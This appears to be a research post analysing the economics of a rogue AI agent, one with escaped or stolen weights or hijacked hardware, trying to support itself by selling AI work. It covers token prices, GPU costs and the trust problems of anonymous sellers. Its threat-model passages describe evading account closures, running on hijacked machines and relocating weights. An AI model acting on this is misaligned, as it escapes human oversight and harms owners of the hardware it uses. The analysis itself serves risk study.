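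Open-weight models come closest to Bertrand's identical goods. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the same model, so sellers differ mainly in price, speed and reliability. For example, Fireworks, an American hosting company, sells access to the Chinese model Kimi K3 and guarantees that it will not keep clients' data. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that open-weight models had grown to about a third of use by late 2025. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight use. A year later, no model had more than a quarter, and new ones could win a large share within weeks. The researchers infer that users find it easy to switch, but OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more readily than a company that has built its software around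 one supplier.

The second premise is therefore roughly right for cheap models. A rogue agent running an open-weight model would compete with many businesses running the same model, and it could expect to charge little more than they pay for computing. However, the evidence comes from prices and market shares, not from the hosting companies' actual profits.

### Whether clients respond to lower prices

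One result from the OpenRouter study seems to contradict this. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If clients cared so little about price, undercutting would win a seller almost no business, so sellers would have little reason to cut prices as Bertrand's mechanism requires.

The comparison is cross-sectional, meaning that it sets different models side by side. It therefore can't show what would happen if one model changed its price and everything else stayed the same. Expensive models are usually better, and clients use better models more. The slope in the data mixes the two effects:

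observed slope = −(effect of price) + (effect of quality) × (how much quality rises with price)

Suppose a 1 percent price cut causes a 2 percent increase in a model's use. If the quality term is +1.94, the observed slope is −0.06, in the middle of the range that Aubakirova and colleagues found. With that slope, a model that costs 100 times as much as another gets only about a quarter less use. The expensive model probably does things the cheaper one can't, so the comparison is weak evidence about two sellers of the same model. Popularity may also affect price, because the developer of a sought-after model can charge more for it.

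If the figure measured cause and effect, developers' price cuts would also be hard to explain, because a developer could double its price, lose about 4 percent of its use and almost double its revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Sacra reports that GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed a few weeks after OpenAI cut its price by 80 percent. This only suggests that the price cut increased use, since the model was also new and there is no earlier ranking for comparison.

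A better test would compare companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, because quality would be nearly constant. It would also more closely resemble the choice facing a client who could buy the same model's work from a rogue agent or an identified business.

### Frontier models

Competition has not pushed the price of the most capable models down to the cost of serving them. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, almost seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore about 85 percent, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

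The gross margin had also grown sharply from 12 percent a year earlier, when Anthropic spent about $1.02 billion on serving customers and took in $1.16 billion in revenue. Prices fell between the two periods, but the cost of serving each customer must have fallen much faster. Anthropic kept most of the savings, which would have gone to its customers under Bertrand competition.

OpenAI's gross margin was lower than Anthropic's, at 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion and direct costs of $3.5 billion, mostly for running its models. These figures come from documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders and that The Information obtained, as reported by 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The margin had been 33 percent a year earlier. OpenAI serves a very large number of people for free, which may explain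 part of the gap with Anthropic.

Neither figure cleanly measures the markup on a frontier model, because each covers a whole company, including its cheap models and subscriptions. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them. If those payments fall outside the direct cost of serving customers, the true markup is smaller. Gross margin also leaves out research and training. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which accounts for most of its expenses, was 15 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second. Even so, a gross margin of 85 percent is far too high for the price to be close to the cost of running the model.

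Switching costs probably explain little of this. Herrera and Kahn report that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, although the company has been offering discounts to those who commit for several years. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new ones come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

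A better explanation is that clients do not regard the top models as interchangeable. Du found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Across the four quarters Du compares, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, because no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs. The premium was back to 23 times in the following quarter, so one cheap and capable rival did not permanently lower the price of the models clients considered best.

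In *The moat is moot*, a blog post about the value of AI companies, Nicolas (2026) accepts that competition turns any particular model into a commodity, but argues that developers can still profit by staying ahead. On this view, a developer earns a markup by having a better model than its competitors, and keeps it until one of them catches up.

A rogue agent could undercut a price that includes such a markup, but only if it has its own copy of a comparable model. The bug fix that costs a customer $2.66 with Fable 5.2 would cost Anthropic about $0.39 to serve if the company-wide margin applies.

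| Seller | Cost of the session | Left over at a price of $2.66 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $0.39 | $2.27 |
| An agent with its own copy and the developer's costs | $0.39 | $2.27 |
| An agent with its own copy and four times the developer's costs | $1.57 | $1.09 |
| An agent that buys the model through the API | $2.66 | $0 |

An agent that pays for the API also pays the developer's markup, so it can't undercut the official price without losing money, however large the developer's profit is. An agent with a weaker open-weight model avoids the markup but has to compete with cheap models, which sell for far less than $2.66 a session.

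The agent with its own copy could be a frontier model that escaped with its weights, or one that stole another model's. If the developer published the weights, anyone could run the model, and competition among hosting companies would soon eliminate the markup. The copy is therefore valuable only while few others have it. It also loses its value once the developer releases something better, as in the GPT-3 example.

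With an 85 percent margin, the developer could respond with a large price cut, but it would have little reason to do so for a single agent. In a 1983 paper on "judo economics", Judith Gelman and Steven Salop showed that a large seller may tolerate an entrant that stays small, because matching its price would mean giving every existing customer a discount. A 1 percent price cut would have cost Anthropic about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026. A rogue agent fixing bugs for $2 each would take a negligible amount of business, so it could probably keep undercutting the developer as long as its model remained competitive.

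For frontier models, the second premise is false at current prices. The agent in the table could have $2.27 to cover any discount for anonymity and any extra costs of its own, whereas the simple version of the argument implies it would have nothing.

### Subscriptions

Subscriptions make up about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, individuals pay $20 a month for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for Max, which has higher limits. Enterprise customers can pay $20 a seat, but they also pay API rates for their usage, so the flat fee is a bargain mainly for individuals and small teams.

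A subscriber who uses enough tokens pays less than their list price. The bug fix with Opus 5.5 uses $1.48 of tokens, so $200 would buy about 135 such fixes through the API. A programmer on the $200 plan who runs seven such sessions every working day gets more than 135 a month for the same price, provided the plan's limits allow it.

A company can sell tokens below list price and still cover its costs. If Anthropic spends 15 cents to serve each dollar of tokens, the programmer would need about 900 sessions a month before the company lost money. OpenAI has much less room. At its average margin, it would lose money on any subscriber who used more than about $1.60 of tokens for each dollar of the fee. Some heavy users probably exceed that level, and lighter users make up for them. The company-wide figures do not show how many subscribers are above or below it.

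The distinction makes almost no difference to a rogue agent. A client within the plan's limits pays nothing extra for the next job, so even an agent that has its own copy of a frontier model and can fix the bug for $0.39 cannot undercut the official price. It would have to earn the $0.39 and make up for its anonymity entirely through the surrounding work or something the subscription lacks. But a subscriber who has used up the month's allowance and pays for extra use is paying for tokens again, and an agent with its own copy can undercut the markup on them.

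## What it costs a rogue agent to do the work

The argument's third premise is that a rogue agent's costs are at least as high as those of the companies it competes with. Whether this is true depends on how the agent gets its computing power. It could buy tokens from an AI developer, rent hardware and run a model itself, or use hardware that someone else is paying for.

### Buying tokens

An agent can be a fairly simple program that sends every decision to a model through an API. Its cost on a job is then the official price, A, plus an overhead, o, for the server that runs the program, payment fees and the tokens it spends looking for work. Since C = A + o, the margin becomes:

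M = T + Q − D − o

The price of tokens cancels out of the agent's profit, so the agent gains nothing from a price cut. Buying tokens from the developer is cheap when work is irregular, since the agent buys few between jobs. However, the developer can close the account, and the agent's program can do nothing without a model. An agent that buys an open-weight model's tokens from a hosting company has the same costs, but it could move to another host of the same model.

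### Renting hardware

An agent with its own copy of a model can rent GPUs, the chips that run most large models. In the autumn of 2026, prices for one common type, Nvidia's H100, varied fourfold:

| Where the price comes from | One H100 for an hour |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, on demand | $11.06 |
| Amazon Web Services, on demand | $6.88 |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| Index of actual transactions | $2.74 |
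| Massed Compute, a small provider | $2.73 |

The first two figures are the prices of eight-GPU servers in Laurent (2026), *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, divided by eight. The median, which covers 34 providers, and the index come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The last price comes from Mills (2026), *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*.

Newer chips have become much more expensive to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median price of the latest generation at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024, although the mix of listings also changed. Early in 2026, even customers who could pay could not always rent chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes high prices and "almost no availability".

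Meanwhile, the price of tokens fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent that rents GPUs therefore pays more for compute while competing with sellers of cheaper tokens. It can offset some of this disadvantage by switching to a more efficient open-weight model, but it can't offset price cuts that come out of a developer's profits.

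Large companies do not always get lower rental prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that long-term contracts can cost more than renting on demand, because some companies pay extra to guarantee hardware for later. Owning the hardware saves more. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that a third of the rental price is the cloud provider's markup, which an owner does not pay. Bulk electricity contracts save less. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even free power would save only a few percent of the rent.

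### Why large providers serve tokens more cheaply

The biggest advantage of a large provider is that it has many customers at once. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. If 100 users are waiting for their next token, the GPU can read the weights once and use them for all 100. Engineers call this batching. For the simplest case, a model on one GPU with short prompts, Erdil gives the GPU time per token as:

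time per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / F )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the speed at which the GPU reads memory and F the speed at which it does arithmetic. The first term is the time spent reading weights, which the whole batch shares, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic, which the GPU does separately for each request. The cost per token falls in proportion to batch size until the two terms are equal, at b = pF/2B. With Erdil's estimates of what an H100 achieves in practice, that happens at about 280 requests.

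For each token, an H100 takes about 28 milliseconds to read the parameters of a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, so one user gets 35 tokens a second. In theory, the same GPU could serve 280 users at once, each at that speed, for the same rent. In practice it serves fewer, because it also needs memory for each user's text. Erdil's efficient setup for Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, handles 136 requests at once on seven GPUs.

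Many large open-weight models need even more users to be efficient. They are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. This reduces the arithmetic, but all of the experts still have to fit in GPU memory, as *CRAFT* (2026) points out. Different requests also use different experts, so in a small batch few requests share each read of an expert's weights. Erdil's efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 has 54 GPUs and handles 247 requests at once, at $1.10 per million tokens. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, DeepSeek spreads its models over many servers to get larger batches.

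*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the effect by sending requests to a rented H100 at different rates. The GPU cost $6.98 an hour and ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million tokens written | Multiple of the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 |
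| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2 |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0 |

The number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate times how long each one takes. At ten requests a second, each taking about three seconds, the GPU was working on about 30 at once, and its tokens still cost two and a half times the minimum. An agent doing one job at a time would put a load on the GPU at or below that in the top row.

The table also shows that added scale eventually stops helping, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found diminishing returns. One busy GPU running a small model is nearly as efficient as a thousand, so an agent with enough clients could match a large company's cost per token. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, it would need enough clients to keep dozens of GPUs busy.

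Large providers also employ engineers to make their models run faster. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed at which Llama 3.1 405B can write at a given cost. Patil found that storing weights at lower precision increased an H100's maximum output by 31 to 74 percent, depending on the model. Mistakes can be expensive, as in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), where splitting one model across eight GPUs instead of four made its tokens 3.7 times as expensive. But these techniques are public, and free software includes many of them. An agent that can do paid programming could probably apply them too, so the providers' engineering advantage seems less secure than the advantage of having many customers.

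### The cost of an idle server

A server costs the same to rent whether or not it has work to do:

cost per token = hourly rent / (maximum tokens per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of paid time in which the hardware does useful work. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* measured 7,241 tokens a second, or 26.1 million an hour, from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on four H100s. At $2.74 an hour per GPU, renting all four costs $10.96 an hour.

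| | Busy 90% of the time | Busy 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per hour | 23.5 million | 3.9 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.47 | $2.80 |

The same server costs six times as much per token when it is busy 15 percent of the time as when it is busy 90 percent.

A lone agent would need a lot of work to keep the server busy even 15 percent of the time. The bug fix in the earlier example involves about 130,000 tokens, not counting text that the model rereads from a cache. If reading a token takes about as much server time as writing one, as it did in these measurements, the server could do more than 700 such fixes a day at 15 percent use. An agent with ten fixes a day would use 0.2 percent of the server's capacity. The rent is $263 a day, so each fix would cost the agent about $26, while the client could have Claude Opus 5.5 fix the bug for $1.56.

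The agent could save up its ten jobs and do them in one rented hour, for about $1.10 per job. It would then need something cheaper, such as a small model or an API, to find work and answer clients during the other 23 hours. It would also have to find clients willing to wait, and developers already charge half price for work that can wait.

Work that can wait can also cost less per token. Patil found that when a GPU was fully loaded, some users waited several seconds for the first token. Keeping delays short enough for a live product raised the cost per token by 13 to 91 percent. An agent translating documents overnight could avoid this extra cost if it had enough documents to fill the GPU.

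### Running a large open-weight model or buying its tokens

DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights and sells access to the models, has disclosed what it cost to serve V3 and R1 for a day. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek used about 227 servers with eight GPUs each, which cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. That comes to 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading. At DeepSeek's prices for R1, the theoretical profit was 545 percent of the cost, so customers would have paid about $3.34 per million tokens written.

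A lone agent running DeepSeek-V3 would pay far more per token than DeepSeek does. Erdil estimates that the model can generate at most 215 tokens a second for a single request, using 14 H100s. At $2 an hour each, the H100s cost $28 an hour and produce 774,000 tokens in that time, or $36 per million tokens. That is about 11 times DeepSeek's price and 70 times its cost. To bring its own cost down to DeepSeek's price, the agent would need at least 11 requests in progress at all hours, and more in practice, because each one slows the others down. When demand drops at night, DeepSeek uses its spare servers for research and training.

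Larger models also need more hardware before they can do any work. According to *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), the Chinese model Kimi K2 takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory and needs 16 A100s, an older type of GPU, to generate 800 tokens a second. At the $1.35 an hour that Massed Compute charges for an A100, the agent would pay $21.60 an hour, or nearly $16,000 a month. Even if it always had work, its tokens would cost $7.50 per million.

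Running the model can still be cheaper than buying its tokens if the host charges a large markup. Erdil compared hosts' prices for two Llama models with the rent of the GPUs needed to run them and found that the hosts appeared to charge less than double that cost. If a host keeps its GPUs 90 percent busy and charges twice its cost, an agent with the same rent and software breaks even when its own GPUs are 45 percent busy. Few lone sellers are likely to have that much steady work. An agent might still rent GPUs, even though buying tokens would be cheaper, so that no company can cut off its access to the model.

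### Computing the agent does not pay for

The strongest objection to the third premise is that the agent may pay nothing for its computing. A commenter in the first LessWrong thread raised this about a worm on hijacked machines, and it also applies if a supporter donates the hardware. In both cases C is close to zero, and the margin becomes A + T + Q − D. In the sales records example, with a $20 anonymity discount, the agent keeps $16 instead of $10, and it can undercut any seller that pays rent.

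Most of the cost of running a model is the hardware. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), running a small model on a GPU the user already owned cost at most half a cent per million tokens, at least 40 times less than cheap commercial APIs. But at a million tokens a day, the savings would take 24 years to cover the price of an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU. An agent that gets the hardware for free benefits from the low running cost immediately.

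An agent with free hardware also pays nothing while idle. The agent with ten bug fixes a day no longer has to pay $263 in rent, which helps it far more than cheaper tokens do. It could keep running on income from occasional jobs that would never cover the rent on the same server.

As with a machine it owned, though, the agent could rent the hardware out instead of working. The amount that labor adds is:

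value added by labor = (y − s) × g × h

Here y is what the agent earns by working for an hour on one GPU, s is what it would get by renting the GPU out for that hour, g is the number of GPUs and h is the number of hours it holds them. If its work brings in $3.50 an hour on an H100 that it could rent out for $2.74, working earns it only 76 cents an hour more than renting. If the work brings in $2, the agent would do better to rent the GPU out. Legitimate companies face the same choice. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI startups have been quietly trying to rent out servers.

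A rogue agent probably could not rent out its servers at the market rate, because customers need a server to stay available and have to trust the operator with their data. Finished work is easier to sell, because a client who has received a translation no longer needs the server. If the agent could get only 50 cents an hour in rent, work that paid $2 an hour would earn it $1.50 more than renting. For an agent without a good way to rent out its hardware, labor may be the best way to turn computing into money.

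The distinction between labor and resale value also doesn't affect whether the agent can support itself, since it can spend the whole $3.50. It matters because the agent's income depends on how much hardware it holds and for how long:

income ≤ y × g × h

If competition keeps the price of ordinary AI work near the rent of the hardware, y will be close to that rent. Eight H100s held for ten days would then bring in at most about $5,300, however many clients the agent had, and only if the hardware was busy the whole time. When the agent lost the hardware, the income would stop until it found more or rented some at the market price. The ceiling would be several times higher for an agent with its own copy of a frontier model, because the price of frontier work includes a large markup. It would be much lower on consumer machines. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* values an hour on an RTX 5090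 at 55 cents, and a single card can hold only a small model, whose work sells for very little.

The third premise is therefore false for an agent with free computing. Such an agent can make money on ordinary jobs, but its earnings are mostly the value of the hardware.

### Other costs and savings

Wherever its computing comes from, a rogue agent also has to find clients and replace the accounts it loses. Its cost per job is roughly:

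C = c + b/w + L/n

Each completed job costs the agent c + b/w + L/n on average. Here c is the cost of computing for the job itself, b is the cost of each bid, and w is the share of bids the agent wins. L is what it loses when a marketplace or payment company closes its account, including any unpaid balance, and n is the number of jobs it completes before that happens. Suppose the agent buys $1.56 of tokens for a bug fix, spends 10 cents on each bid and wins one bid in 30. It loses $60 with each closed account, after 20 jobs on average. Bidding then adds $3 per job and closed accounts add another $3, so the job costs $7.56, almost five times as much as the tokens. If computing were free for both jobs and bids, the agent would still lose $3 per job through closed accounts.

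Clients buy official products directly from the developer, so the developer doesn't have to bid for the work. Human freelancers do, but they can recover the cost of bidding from a $44 bug fix more easily than the agent can from a $2 one.

An agent that rents hardware may also have to move when a provider closes its account. Copying Kimi K2's 1,000 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, during which the new machines cost about $48 to rent. The agent would probably lose more from forfeited prepaid rent and missed deadlines.

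A rogue agent has no training costs to recover and no staff to pay. This gives it an advantage over a developer whose prices include the cost of research, as Anthropic's do, but only if the agent has its own copy of a comparable model. Companies that host open-weight models did not pay to train them either. If competition has pushed prices down to the cost of running the models, those prices include nothing for training.

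Staff costs add little to the price of a token at a large provider. A team that cost $10,000 a day would add 6 cents per million tokens at DeepSeek's volume. The agent has to do its own administration, which also uses computing power.

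## Why an anonymous seller has to charge less

According to the argument's fourth premise, a client who can get the same work at the same price from a rogue agent or an identified company will choose the company. The agent therefore has to offer a discount, which is D in the margin formula. At its simplest, D is the expected cost to the client of whatever is more likely to go wrong with an anonymous seller:

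D = π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + …

Each π is the added probability of one kind of problem, and ℓ is the cost of that problem. The sales records example assumed a $20 discount, which is what a client would want if hiring the agent added a 0.5 percent chance of a leak that would cost $4,000.

This formula does not include the price of the job. If cheaper computing cut that price from $6 to 60 cents, a leak would still cost $4,000, and the discount would be 33 times the price of the official product.

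### What a business gets from an identified supplier

A company that buys an official product gets a contract it can enforce in court, usually with terms on confidentiality. It may also get an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's costs if someone else sues. In December 2023, Anthropic announced commercial terms that committed it to defending business customers against copyright claims over their authorized use of its models and paying any settlements it approved. The customer can also contact support staff and expect the supplier to still be in business next year. A rogue agent can make the same promises, but the client has nobody to sue if the agent breaks them, and the agent may have lost its account or server by the time a bug fix needs correcting.

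These protections matter less on small jobs. Developers' terms generally disclaim responsibility for mistakes in the output, and no customer would sue over a failed $1.56 bug fix. The contract is worth most when the work involves confidential data or access to the client's systems, because a rare failure there could cost the client far more than the price of the job.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

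Even an honest agent has to give a discount, because clients can't tell it apart from dishonest ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how damaging this can be, using the example of used cars. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers, but only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars drop out, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price. No cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

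The market for anonymous AI work need not collapse so completely, because good work can cost much less than it is worth. If a fraction h of anonymous sellers deliver and the rest take the money and disappear, a client who could otherwise use the official product will pay at most:

P = h × (A + T)

In the sales records example, A + T is $36 and the work costs the agent $6, so the agent can cover its costs if at least one in six anonymous sellers is honest. On a quick job where the client's alternative costs $7 and the agent's cost is still $6, at least six in seven would have to be honest. A few swindlers are therefore enough to ruin the market for simple work with thin margins.

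Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licenses as ways to counter the problem. A guarantee from a seller the client can't find is worth little. A rogue agent can't get a license that requires a legal identity, but it could still try to build a reputation.

### The cost of building a reputation

A good name keeps a seller honest only if the seller would lose money by ruining it. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assumed that courts enforce nothing and showed that a company will still keep its promises if customers pay enough above cost that the profit on future sales exceeds the gain from cheating once. Spending that the company could not recover if customers left, such as advertising, also discourages cheating. AI developers have a great deal of such spending at stake, while an agent that rents its hardware by the hour has almost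 none.

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know who the seller is and that a seller who cheats cannot return under a new name. They also point out that customers won't trust a seller if everyone knows when it will close. It would cheat on its last sale, so customers wouldn't trust it then. That would leave it no reason to be honest on the sale before, and so on back to the first. A rogue agent usually has no known closing date, so some trust is possible, but the likelihood of an early end makes honesty harder to sustain.

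Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of a well-known 1983 article, worked out how large the extra profit has to be. If c(q) is the cost of work of quality q, and c(q₀) is the cost of the worst work that anyone can sell, the price of good work from an established seller is:

p(q) = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

Here r is the interest rate over the time customers take to discover the quality of what they bought. A newcomer has to sell its first good work at the price of the lowest-quality work, c(q₀). If newcomers could charge more, swindlers would enter the market, sell one bad job and leave.

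Suppose a careful job costs the seller $6, a careless one costs $2, and the discount rate r is 1 percent per job. An established seller charges $6.04. A newcomer charges $2 for its first careful job, loses $4, and then earns it back at 4 cents a job. This is worthwhile for a company that expects to stay in business indefinitely. The agent in the earlier bug-fix example loses its account after 20 jobs on average, so it would recover only about 63 cents of the $4, in present value, before it had to start again under a new name.

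To break even, the agent would have to charge about $6.25 once established, while longer-lived competitors charge $6.04. Clients who knew how briefly such names last would also have good reason to distrust any lower price, because the agent would then make more by doing one careless job and disappearing than by protecting its name. In practice the entry cost is probably higher, since newcomers in Shapiro's model earn their reputation with a single sale.

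### Names that cost nothing to replace

If swindlers can easily change their names, clients have to be wary of everyone new. Friedman and Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a game in which strangers are repeatedly paired at random. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

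When players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except known cheats. If new names are free, a cheat can keep the gain from cheating and come back as a newcomer. The remedy is to let established players take advantage of newcomers some of the time. A newcomer's loss has to cancel the gain from cheating, so a player who takes a new name loses roughly one period's normal earnings. That is about 1% of earnings for a player who keeps a name for 100 periods, but about half for one who has to replace it every other period.

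Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement produces much more cooperation than treating newcomers badly. Clients would therefore still have a reason to treat newcomers badly even after meeting many honest agents. Friedman and Resnick suggest that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. Among people who traded game cards online, the newcomer had to send a card first and hope that the other person would reciprocate.

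An agent could avoid repeatedly starting over at a lower price by keeping one name. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that disposable identities are the usual cause of bad behavior online, and that anonymity itself is less of a problem. If the agent signed all its work with the same cryptographic key, it could prove to past clients that it was the same seller even after a marketplace had closed its account. However, its reviews would remain on the closed account, and a name that clients recognized would also make it easier for marketplaces and payment companies to find the agent and shut it out again.

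### What a first review is worth

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais 2013) measured how much a new seller gains from a track record on oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became part of Upwork. In 2010, Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for a job of up to ten hours typing census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, Pallais hired 952 at random and gave those who did the work a public rating from one to five.

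Pallais hired some applicants who had never had a job on oDesk. Of those she did not hire, 12 percent found work there in the next two months, and the group's average earnings were $10, including those who earned nothing. Of those who got the job and an ordinary short review, 30 percent found more work, and average earnings were $27. The improvement came from the rating. While the workers were still doing the job, their profiles already showed that someone had hired them, but other employers were no more likely to hire them until the ratings appeared.

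Employers had reason to be cautious. About 18 percent of the people Pallais hired did no recorded work. Of those who returned the spreadsheet, 30 percent had filled in more than a third of the cells incorrectly. Pallais argues that some newcomers cannot find work even at a wage of zero, because explaining the job and waiting for the result cost the employer more than the work is likely to be worth.

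Each time a rogue agent changed its name, it would return to the group in which 12 percent found work. Its average earnings over two months would then pay for less than an hour on the four-GPU server described earlier. This understates what an agent could earn, because it could apply for far more jobs than a person and would not be limited to typing at $3 an hour. But a good review also takes time to raise earnings. Across everyone Pallais hired, the gain in earnings was about $20 after two months and $66 after six, by which time an agent might well have lost the name under which it received the review.

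### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A freelancer with no reviews could once make up for it with a thoughtful application. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the marketplace Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application responded to the details of the job. Before ChatGPT, an application that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Better applications also predicted that the worker would finish the job. After AI made such applications easy to write, employers gave them much less weight, and they no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

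Newcomers also faced more competition:

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Share of applications from workers never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of awarded jobs that went to the lowest bidder | 23.7% | 16.4% |

If the agent's chance of winning the bug-fix job fell by the same proportion, it would spend $6.67 on bids for each job it won, up from $3. The last row also doesn't suggest that a very low bid is an easy way to get work, though with twice as many bidders, each will win less often.

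Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carry no information and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Employers who can't recognize ability choose more on price, and the less able workers in the study's data tended to have lower costs. A low-priced agent of middling ability might do well in such a market. The simulation holds AI's other effects on the market fixed, though, so it leaves out the jobs that clients stop posting because an official product can do them.

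### Why clients paid more for closed models

Clients may also pay extra for a familiar supplier when choosing between AI models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers and licensed partners can sell, on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open-weight models cost 84 percent less on average and scored about 90 percent as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but they accounted for only about 21 percent of tokens and 4 percent of spending. Some customers chose closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open-weight alternative. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching these customers to the better and cheaper models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent.

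Switching costs, trust in a brand or aversion to foreign models could explain the pattern, but the data cannot separate these causes. Switching costs probably explain little of it, since OpenRouter lets customers change models easily.

Much of the rest may come from differences in quality that the tests missed. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the closed models' most impressive advantages don't show up on public benchmarks. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in 61 percent of attempts, while one at 98 percent does so in 36 percent. A customer running long tasks could reasonably pay several times as much for the first model, even if the two scored similarly on single questions.

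Later figures also make deep distrust of open-weight models an unlikely explanation, because customers moved to these models quickly once they were suitable. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter had reached about a third by late 2025. In a more recent but undated post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts the share at 69 percent of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. That would be about a quarter of spending if the price gap had stayed the same.

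The companies selling open-weight models on OpenRouter were identified businesses. Nagle and Yue's results may show how much customers will pay for a model they know, but they do not measure the discount for an anonymous seller. At most, they suggest that a low price is not enough to win clients who have doubts about what they are buying.

### Work that is easy to check

The strongest reply to the fourth premise is that clients do not need to trust a seller whose work they can check before they pay. If code has to pass a set of tests, or a computer can verify a mathematical proof, the seller's name hardly matters. Klein and Leffler note that cheating is a smaller problem when buyers can judge more of the quality in advance. In Shapiro's formula, checking raises q₀, the lowest quality anyone can sell, close to q, the quality the client wants. The entry cost, c(q) − c(q₀), then shrinks toward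 zero, so an agent could change its name after every job at little expense.

Marketplaces already provide some of what this requires. Freelancer.com enforces payment, lets clients pay for a job in stages, and settles disputes for a fee. With escrow, a third party holds the client's money until the work arrives. An agent could also deposit a bond that it would forfeit for bad work, although Friedman and Resnick point out that someone would then have to judge the work.

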